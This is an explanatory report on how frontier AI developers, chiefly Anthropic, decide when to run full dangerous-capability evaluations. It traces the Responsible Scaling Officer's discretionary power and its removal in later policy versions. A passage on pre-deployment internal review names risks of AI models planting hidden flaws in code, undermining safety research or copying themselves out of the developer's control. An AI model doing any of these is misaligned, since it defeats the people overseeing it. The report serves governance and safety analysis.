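# Internal Authority to Order Full Dangerous-Capability Testing at Frontier AI Developers

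## What is full dangerous-capability testing, and why must someone decide when to run it?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test some of those models for abilities that could enable catastrophic harm. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, might measure whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it can do the work of the company's own AI researchers. The full set of tests can take weeks and needs outside specialists, so developers do not run it on every model. For each new or improved model, someone has to decide whether to run the full set or only a quicker check.

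Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had written rules that settled some of those cases under version 2 of its safety policy. In the rest, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a named staff member, could order the full tests.

Arrangements like this are only a few years old. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for and responds to catastrophic risks. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks. By March 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted a framework, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams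 and Freund.

### What the full tests involve

Anthropic called the full set a comprehensive assessment, which version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) divided into four parts. Staff map the threat models, meaning who might misuse the model, how, and which missing skill currently holds them back. They design and run the tests, and check that a poor score reflects the model rather than a fault in the test. They try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. Finally, they forecast how much the scores will rise before the next round of testing as training continues and elicitation improves.

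All this is meant to show that the model is unlikely to reach a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If staff could not show that a model fell short of the threshold, Anthropic committed to act as though the model had passed it.

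A test without elicitation can mislead badly, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and in a raw score a refusal looks the same as ignorance. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the kind of document developers publish with a model to describe its tests, reports that Astra scored 63% on a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability presumably lies between the two scores, since it would have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly. To reduce this problem, testers often use a version without the refusal training, and give it search tools, better prompts and supporting software. OpenAI still treats its evaluations in general as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because more prompting, fine-tuning or longer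 runs might reveal more.

One example from biology is the uplift trial Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small number of partners in April 2026. An uplift trial compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours, within a three-day window, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 as the threshold for notable capability, which the model did not meet. The groups were small (the control group, which had only the internet, had six people), so the averages are rough.

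More than a dozen virologists, immunologists and other specialists also tested how much the model could help with each stage of a weapons programme. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. None of them gave it a 4, which would have meant that its insight matched that of a world-leading expert.

Automated AI research requires a different kind of evidence. The fear is that a model able to replace whole research teams could speed up fields such as weapons development, or AI itself, fast enough to upset international security. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 later in 2026, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. In one internal test, CoBench,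 the model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and must diagnose a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a true substitute for its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the model for ten business days, saw its scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

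Anthropic relied chiefly on its own staff's experience of using the model, not on either finding. It had stopped running its older automated tasks because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. The tasks it listed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 included training a language model and building a compiler. Even the fullest testing in this field now includes a good deal of opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

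### What the tests cost

Much of the expense is people's time. Besides the virology trial, Anthropic asked ten more biologists to spend up to 16 hours each trying to construct a credible catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview's help. Those ten and the twelve people who used the model in the virology trial, all with doctorates, could have spent up to 352 hours in total, not counting the time of the control group, the graders, the specialist panel or the employees who designed both exercises. An Anthropic trial in 2025 was similar in scale: groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists that trial but none for the six other developers it covers, though OpenAI has since referred to its own laboratory uplift studies.

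Full testing also causes delays. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment and the decision that followed within about a month. Trials with human participants are so slow that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, then used automated scores to argue that the released version had comparable abilities. Some checks now also delay a company's own use of a model. For the first time, Anthropic kept an early version of Mythos Preview from widespread internal use until it had finished a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour.

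At Anthropic's current pace of releases, a month-long assessment of each model would mean almost continuous testing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 appeared on 28 May, the card for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Commercial pressure also discourages long assessments. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, answered that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

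Anthropic ran a shorter set of tests on Sonnet 5 because it judged that the model did not push the capability frontier. It ran five automated biology evaluations and held no expert sessions or uplift trials. Anthropic's general reason for omitting such work is that the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment for a model behind the frontier. That argument is reasonable for known weapons, because Anthropic was already giving Sonnet 5 the protections it uses for models that might help novices make them, so a worse result on that threshold would have changed little. The omission mattered more for novel weapons, where Anthropic's case rested on automated scores and a comparison with Opus 4.8.

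### Rules and judgement

A developer can decide in advance when to run the full assessment by setting a fixed trigger, a rule that makes the assessment compulsory once some condition holds. Under Version 2.2, staff began with a preliminary assessment, a less extensive check of whether the model was notably more capable than the last one to go through the full tests. They had to run the full tests if the model showed at least a fourfold gain in Effective Compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective Compute expresses better performance as an equivalent amount of training, so a fourfold gain means that the new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done if trained with four times the computing power.

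The alternative is a discretionary trigger, which lets a person or committee require a comprehensive assessment when no fixed trigger applies. Version 2.2 gave the RSO this power in a single sentence.

Rules are predictable, so staff can book specialists early, and a product team cannot easily argue its way out of testing in the week of a launch. Outsiders can also check some rules, such as whether six months have passed, although only Anthropic has the numbers to tell whether a model has made a fourfold gain. Some laws use a simpler measure, the raw amount of computing used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for legal compliance, relies on such thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

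A fixed rule can miss dangerous improvements because its measures are imperfect. Anthropic described Effective Compute as a fairly new concept and its measurement as an open research question. The company planned to track it during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and used the calendar for later improvements because it had no metric for them. A model could improve sharply in one dangerous skill but stay under the fourfold threshold because its average across tasks moved little. The rule could also miss an existing model that received much better tools three months after its last assessment. An officer who hears about either case from the engineers can order the tests before the rule requires them.

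Lists of dangers go out of date too. In May 2025 Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, only a commitment to keep assessing the risk. Less than a year later it reported that Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. By August 2026 OpenAI regarded its original framework as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

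Discretion has its own weakness, because the person exercising it works for the company. Williams and Freund describe an incentive that Anthropic acknowledged in its old policy: declaring a threshold reached would bring costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The same incentive presumably affects the earlier decision about whether to test. Outsiders will also struggle to distinguish an officer who considered the tests and sensibly declined from one who never considered them. This is a good reason to add discretion to fixed rules rather than replace them with it. In version 2.2, the clause allowed the RSO to add a full assessment but not to waive one that the rules required.

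### Testing too little and testing too much

The decision-maker can err by skipping tests that would have found a danger or by ordering tests that find nothing new. Unnecessary testing wastes money and specialists' time and delays a product, but the company can see these losses and recover from them. Too little testing may lead the company to deploy a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and some of the resulting harms, such as the spread of an engineered pathogen, can't be reversed.

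For regulatory purposes, Anthropic counts a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a full round of tests cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would be worth running on financial grounds alone if it had more than a 1 in 200 chance of averting a $1 billion loss. The chance may well be lower than that for a model plainly weaker than one that has already had the full tests. But when nobody is sure how the new model compares, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the chance is so low.

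The developer also pays for excess testing immediately, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to test too little, even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic has offered a partial counter-argument, that a careful developer that slows down alone may lose the lead to less careful ones. But Anthropic was discussing a halt to work until strong safeguards were ready, and a month of tests is a much smaller delay.

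Developers can sometimes apply stronger safeguards while it is still unclear whether a model needs them, as OpenAI did for Astra in biology. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to novices, and Astra passed the score indicating that capability on three of four tests. OpenAI suspected that two of those tests had become too easy to be informative, but still treated the model as High. A developer can only do this with safeguards it has already built.

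### Ordering tests, judging results and stopping a release

A company can let different people order a full assessment, judge its results, and decide whether to deploy the model, though people often treat these as one power. At Anthropic under version 2.2, the RSO could order a full assessment alone, but the RSO and the chief executive together judged the results and decided whether to deploy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management and shareholders that helps choose the board.

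At OpenAI, by contrast, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and advises whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) adds that the board committee can delay a release until the company resolves its safety concerns.

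Each power is less useful without the others. If an officer can order tests but cannot stop a release, the company may launch a model despite alarming results. A board committee that can delay a launch has little evidence on which to base that decision if nobody ordered the tests. A company can also withhold a model for reasons unrelated to its testing policy. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to.

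## How could Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer order a full assessment?

The Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment under one sentence in section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. After setting two conditions that made the full tests compulsory, Anthropic added that the officer "may in their discretion determine that a comprehensive assessment is warranted". How much this power mattered depended on how many worrying cases the two conditions missed.

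### When the tests were compulsory

In the preliminary assessment, staff compared a new or existing model with the last one to go through the full tests. If Anthropic released three models in a row after only this assessment, staff still had to compare the fourth with the older, fully tested model. Small improvements would therefore add up until they made the full tests compulsory.

Anthropic classed a model as "notably more capable" if it had either a fourfold gain in Effective Compute or six months of accumulated improvements. If it had neither, Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary unless the Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

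### How Effective Compute works

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an imperfect guide to ability because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. Effective Compute corrects for this by estimating how many times more compute a baseline model would have needed to match the new model's score. Staff get this figure from a curve that projects how the baseline's score would rise if they trained it with more compute and changed nothing else. Anthropic planned to base the score on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science.

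Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has just put Model A through the full tests. Model A was trained with 100 units of computing power and scores 40% on the mixed test. Staff estimate that each doubling of compute would add 10 points, so the same recipe would score 50% with 200 units and 60% with 400. Four months later, engineers finish Model B. They used only 150 units, but better data and methods raise its score to about 56%, which A's recipe would have needed 300 units to reach. B's gain over A is therefore equivalent to tripling the compute, although raw compute grew by only half.

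Neither condition covers B, so only the RSO can require a full assessment of it. A month later the engineers finish Model C, which has 1.5 times B's Effective Compute. Gains in Effective Compute multiply, so C has 4.5 times A's, and the full tests become mandatory.

| Model (invented figures) | Months since A's full assessment | Score | Effective Compute compared with A | Full tests compulsory? |
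|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40% | 1x | Just completed |
| B | 4 | 56% | 3x | No |
| C | 5 | 62% | 4.5x | Yes |

If the officer had ordered a full assessment of B, B would have become the new baseline. C would then have shown only a 1.5-fold gain over a model that staff had tested a month before, and no rule would have required testing it. The next compulsory assessment would have come at 12 times A or, presumably, six months after B's. An early order therefore gave the company information about one model but postponed the deadline for its successors, though the officer could order tests of those too.

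Staff also applied the two conditions separately, so a model could come close to both without meeting either. In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic informally estimated that a year of improvements after pretraining was worth about a threefold increase in compute. At that rate, four months of improvements would be worth about a 1.4-fold increase. Combined with B's threefold gain, that makes about 4.3-fold, more than the fourfold gain that would have made the tests compulsory. But staff would have counted the threefold gain under one condition and the four months under the other, so B would have met neither.

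### Gains the measure could miss

On the same informal estimate, six months of post-training improvements would bring only about a 1.7-fold gain. The calendar rule looks cautious by that standard, since it required the full tests long before those improvements alone reached a fourfold gain. But the estimate is an average, and individual techniques can bring much larger gains.

Anthropic had reason to know this, because a footnote in the policy linked to a survey of such techniques, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The survey estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Matching most of the techniques on the relevant benchmark would have taken more than five times as much training compute, and matching some would have taken more than twenty times as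 much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Toolformer, for instance, a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Prompting a model to reason step by step required no training, and on many benchmarks it helped as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would have.

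These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's fourfold threshold. A calculator helps mainly with arithmetic, whereas a larger training run tends to improve performance broadly, so a twentyfold gain on one benchmark might barely change a weighted average. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' published results and had limited confidence in any single estimate. But for dangerous capabilities, a narrow gain may be what matters, because a biology tool that barely changed the average could still remove the obstacle that had been stopping an attacker.

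Reasoning models brought a broader gain. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before replying, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that this training and the longer thinking together improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

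In one comparison, Epoch AI estimated the gain from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. The estimate assumes that the newer model was essentially the older one with reasoning training added, which Epoch AI considered plausible but could not confirm. Longer thinking accounted for roughly half the gain in multiplicative terms, and a developer can extend a finished model's thinking by letting it write more before it answers.

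The policy is ambiguous about whether a jump like this would have met the fourfold condition. The condition referred to automated tests, which staff can run on a finished model. But a footnote defined Effective Compute by the performance of a pretrained model, which has not yet had reasoning training. On that narrower reading, a tenfold gain from reasoning would have counted only towards the six months. A model that received it one month after a full assessment could have gone another five months without a compulsory one, so it would have been a good candidate for an assessment at the officer's discretion.

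### What the officer could decide

The officer could order the tests on a hunch, because the policy set no standard of evidence. It did not require a particular score, a warning from the engineers or the chief executive's agreement. This was sensible, because the officer would have needed the test results to prove that a model was dangerous.

Anthropic could always do more testing than its policy required, but the clause gave one named person the authority to insist on it, even if colleagues who wanted to launch the model thought the quick check was enough. The RSO was also responsible for overseeing how the company carried out the policy, including whether that work had enough resources. This mattered because an order would have had little effect if no one had the time or computing power to run the tests.

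The RSO could not waive compulsory tests, but whether a model had met one of the fixed conditions was partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic made the RSO responsible for judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. Where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive, but it did not specify whose view would prevail if they disagreed.

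The RSO's authority over interpretation could matter a good deal for the fourfold condition, since someone had to choose the datasets, weight them and fit the curve. In the invented example, Model B is about four percentage points away from a fourfold gain, and a somewhat heavier weighting for coding could close or widen that gap. The policy did not assign those choices to the RSO in particular, but an officer with that authority would presumably have had a say in them.

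The clause was weakest when the officer did not order a full assessment. The policy did not require the officer to explain or even record a decision against one, or to review each model that fell below the fixed conditions. Anthropic promised to publish a summary of the resulting report when it ran a full assessment and deployed the model. A model that had only the quick check would have had no such report, although Anthropic also published model cards describing its evaluations of significant new models.

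Employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy, but an officer who declined to order optional tests had not breached it. An employee who disagreed with the officer would have had to use the separate channels Anthropic promised for other concerns, such as a model's overall level of risk.

The clause also let the officer order only a comprehensive assessment against every relevant threshold. An officer worried about biology alone could ask colleagues for extra biology tests, as anyone at the company could, but could not use the clause to require them. This probably made the officer slower to use the power, because a full assessment could occupy specialists for a month.

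### What an order set in motion

After the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered a full assessment, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant capability threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely accessible techniques for improving a finished model. Anthropic used "widely accessible" to mean techniques that a moderately well-resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The company included this margin for later improvements because someone might steal the model, or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, in the months after testing.

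Each of the four parts of the assessment had to support this case. In the threat modelling, staff had to argue convincingly that they had not left out any route to harm that carried substantial risk. This standard is demanding because the argument has to cover dangers that nobody has examined.

The evaluations had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. For the threshold concerning help to people with basic scientific training, staff compared what an attacker could do with full access to the model against what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. They assumed the attacker had funding and up to a year, but started with no specialist knowledge. Anthropic fixed the comparison at 2023 so it could see how much risk newer models were adding. Comparing against the resources available at the time of testing would have made each model look safer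 as other AI models improved.

Anthropic considered both of its thresholds for automated AI research ruled out if a model could not independently complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model could do such tasks, staff had to begin testing for the thresholds directly.

When eliciting the model's capabilities, staff had to assume that attackers might get around its safeguards or steal it. At a minimum, they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

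The forecasts were less rigorous, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would be informal for the time being. They mattered most after a discretionary order, because the order could postpone the next required assessment. In the hypothetical example, a forecast made during B's assessment might have been the only formal consideration of what C could do.

Anthropic counted its target of about a month from when a model became notably more capable. This wording left a small gap, because the officer might have singled out a model that never met that definition, and the month would then have had no clear starting date. The target was only an ideal, though.

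Staff then wrote a Capability Report that set out the findings, argued that the model was far enough from each threshold and made recommendations about deployment. The chief executive and the RSO read the report and decided together whether its argument succeeded. Anthropic also asked internal teams and outside experts for comments, generally to improve later assessments, though it expected to gather them before making high-stakes decisions. The policy had no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO, so an RSO who had ordered the tests alone could not be sure of having the final say on the results.

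The order was still strong because the burden of proof lay with the people arguing that the model was safe. Before an order, a model below the fixed conditions could go ahead without a formal case that it was safe. After an order, failing to make that case had the same consequences as crossing the threshold, even if no test had shown that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its models were at ASL-2 when it wrote the policy. A model that might have crossed the threshold for helping novices with weapons needed ASL-3, which meant stronger defences against misuse and theft. Staff then had to do a further assessment to check that ASL-3 was enough. If the safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the RSO could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic also committed to pausing the training of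 any other model at least as capable until the stronger security was in place.

Normally, Anthropic could continue training until it reached another fourfold gain in Effective Compute. But if an assessment showed that a model was only just below a threshold, a footnote also allowed the RSO to set a lower limit until the ASL-3 measures were ready. For example, if Model B had scored just under the biological weapons threshold in the full tests, the RSO might have allowed only a twofold gain (again an invented figure).

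This was arguably a greater power than ordering tests, since it could hold up the training of the company's next model. But it required the results of a capability assessment. For a model like B, which met neither fixed condition, the officer would have had to order the assessment first.

### How the clause entered the policy

In the first version of the policy, neither the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) nor the testing rules included a power to order additional assessments. Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The RSO had to ensure that the company kept its commitments and report on progress each quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

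That version relied on a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model still needed a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous. The fourfold interval between tests was smaller than this margin, so a model that narrowly avoided the warning would have only two-thirds of the dangerous level of effective compute by the next tests.

Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, introduced the preliminary assessment and the officer's discretionary power. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because Anthropic had concluded that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise figure. It kept the fourfold interval but not the calculation that had justified it. Informal forecasts partly replaced the margin, and the officer's discretion could cover some of the rest of its function.

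In the changelog, Anthropic noted only that it had expanded the RSO's duties. It did not give this or any other reason for adding the clause. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) drew the more general lesson from the first year that its policies needed more flexibility.

The same revision extended the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. On the updates page, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. It argued that the delay had let staff improve their elicitation, and that a six-month interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The revision also clarified the ambiguous definition of the interval.

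The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy gives them some support. The company found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, and teams short of time might well make such omissions. Because each assessment took about a month, testing every three months would also have occupied staff for a third of the year.

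Still, doubling the interval was a large response to a three-day delay. On Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold annual gain, post-training improvements could now produce a gain of about 1.7 times between compulsory tests, up from about 1.3 times. OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, at around the same time, and o1 made that estimate look low. With the longer interval, more depended on whether the RSO would order an assessment early.

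Anthropic also changed its definition of effective compute. The first version of the policy described it as roughly the compute that would have been needed without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, so better fine-tuning could in principle raise a model's figure. From Version 2.0 onwards, the definition referred to the performance of a pretrained model, and the time-based trigger covered improvements made after pretraining. This made the measure easier to apply, but it also meant that more improvements could lead to a full assessment only through the time-based trigger or the officer's decision.

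Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March 2025, kept the discretionary clause word for word. But an order now involved more work, because the company had added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes and had split its threshold for automated AI research in two. Six weeks later, Version 2.2 narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to guard against but did not change the clause. The RSO therefore held the same power for a little over sixteen months, until Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026.

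## What happened to that power when Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026?

Anthropic removed the officer's express power to order a full assessment when it replaced the whole Responsible Scaling Policy with Version 3.0. It revised the policy four more times by July without restoring the clause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July.

The preliminary assessment and both fixed conditions disappeared along with the clause. The fourfold gain in Effective Compute now appears only in the changelog.

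| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First check on a new model | Preliminary assessment against the last fully tested model | No set procedure |
| What made further work compulsory | A fourfold gain in Effective Compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | The calendar, or Anthropic's own finding that a model is significantly more capable or riskier |
| What the company then had to do | Run the full tests against every relevant threshold | Publish an analysis of the risks |
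| Officer's power to demand more | Could order a full assessment alone | No express power |
| Who judged the result | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in some cases |

### Reports on a calendar

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that only its staff use. For each model, Anthropic documents the evaluations and their results, describes the safeguards, judges how much risk remains and explains why the benefits justify it. Staff can analyse similar models together if they give a reason.

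This closes a gap in the old policy, under which a model that passed the quick check could go ahead without a formal case that it was safe. Every released model that is still available should now eventually be covered by a Risk Report. That may be why Anthropic dropped the officer's clause, which existed to catch models that the rules let through. In the changelog, Anthropic does not mention the clause and describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite.

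Anthropic can include a model in a Risk Report without giving it the full set of tests. Version 3.4 of the policy has no minimum standard for elicitation like the one in version 2.2. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and mentions capability evaluations as one example of how to do this. A few automated tests and a comparison with a stronger model, which is roughly what Claude Sonnet 5 received in biology, could be enough.

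The Risk Reports also lag behind model releases. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 and its second on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to cover every model that was public on the day a report came out. Version 3.4 allows a cut-off date up to 30 days earlier, so that staff don't have to rewrite a long document at short notice. The August report therefore did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, whose system card appeared on 24 July, after the cut-off. At worst, a model released just after the cut-off could go about seven months without a Risk Report, though it would normally have a system card before then.

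### Analyses between reports

Anthropic must also publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations. The first is when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish, and only risks from automated research or misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) count.

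Both rules depend on what "we determine". Anthropic does not specify who makes the determination, what evidence that person needs, or how large a difference counts as significant.

Model 2, an internal Anthropic model, shows how much room this leaves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared its results with those of earlier models. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On a broader index of capabilities, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equated to about a month of progress. Only the first result looks significant, and the policy gives no guidance on which to use. Anthropic did include Model 2 in its August report and described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

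The choice of comparison also matters, because it can let a company make a large advance in small steps without ever having to call one of them significant. Version 3.0 compared a newly released model with those in the latest Risk Report. In May 2026, version 3.3 changed the off-cycle rules so that an analysis in a system card also counts as a baseline. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a Risk Report covers one model and the company then releases four more, each with 1.5 times the Effective Compute of the one before. The fourth has about five times the Effective Compute of the model in the report, so version 2.2 would have required the full tests by then. Under version 3.4, if each model has a system card that discusses its risks, Anthropic need only compare the fourth with the third, a 1.5-fold difference.

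For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, not when staff start using the model. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. If Anthropic announced a model six weeks after staff started using it, and took the first three of those weeks to reach a determination, the analysis would be due more than a week after the announcement.

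The rule for internal models is also narrower than it was in February. It originally covered any risk tied to Anthropic's capability thresholds, so a model with unusual skill in biology could have required an analysis before release. Version 3.4 leaves biology out. This makes some sense, since Anthropic's own employees are unlikely to build a weapon, but someone could still steal the model.

### What the officer can still do

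Under version 3.4, the RSO still interprets the policy, oversees its resources and approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. The RSO and the chief executive also decide together whether each Risk Report is adequate.

An officer who wanted more tests could probably get them by reading "significantly more capable" broadly, or by withholding approval of a release until staff had run the tests. Withholding approval may even be more effective than the old power to order tests, because it delays something the rest of the company wants, but it is also more confrontational. Under version 2.2, the officer could ask for a full assessment without opposing the release, and could cite a sentence in the policy that allowed the request.

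The old clause could only add tests, but an officer who interprets "significantly" can also reduce testing by deciding that a fourfold gain does not qualify. If the officer decides that a model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must give the public an analysis, but the policy does not list the tests that must support that analysis.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the Risk Report, along with the officer and the chief executive, if a major reason for going ahead is the argument that Anthropic's model is dangerous but adds little to the danger because competitors' models are already as capable. In other cases, the board and the trust receive the report only after it is approved, along with the feedback from staff, although since April the trust has also been able to request an external review.

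Anthropic has loosened its rules for that feedback. Version 3.0 of the policy called for separate internal reviewers to look for weak methods and missing evidence. Version 3.4 calls only for "comprehensive internal feedback", which need not come from a separate group. Anthropic also used to promise the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, because some of the material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. Fewer people can therefore notice that a test is missing.

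### The review before internal use

Anthropic has also introduced a review before a model's internal deployment, meaning its use by the company's own staff and systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers this review in its chapter on misalignment. The dangers discussed in that chapter include models that plant hidden flaws in the company's code, undermine its safety research or copy themselves out of its control. A model could do any of these on its first day of internal use, so tests that finish just before the public release would come too late.

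The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was the first of this kind at Anthropic. A day is long enough for automated behavioural tests but not for uplift trials or expert panels, so a 24-hour review could not replace a comprehensive assessment.

Version 3.4 does not require a review before internal use, so it does not assign reviewers or give them the power to demand more tests or block a model. Instead, if Anthropic starts using a significantly riskier model internally between two Risk Reports, it has committed to explaining in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

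A weaker commitment may also protect the review. Anthropic has promised to keep its practices consistent with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, or to report noteworthy changes. If the review counts as one of those safeguards, Anthropic could still shorten or abandon it but would have to disclose the change, generally in a later Risk Report.

### The threshold for automated research

The new policy's most important capability threshold covers automated research, which Anthropic for now evaluates only for AI research. Under version 3.4, as in the assessment of Mythos 5.1, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost (within a factor of five) or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress.

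To conclude that progress has accelerated dramatically, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to advance at double both the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

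Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

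Version 3.0 had described the test more briefly as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to either progress or productivity, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. In July it addressed a case in which progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one, but the overall trend has not changed. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it would have good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

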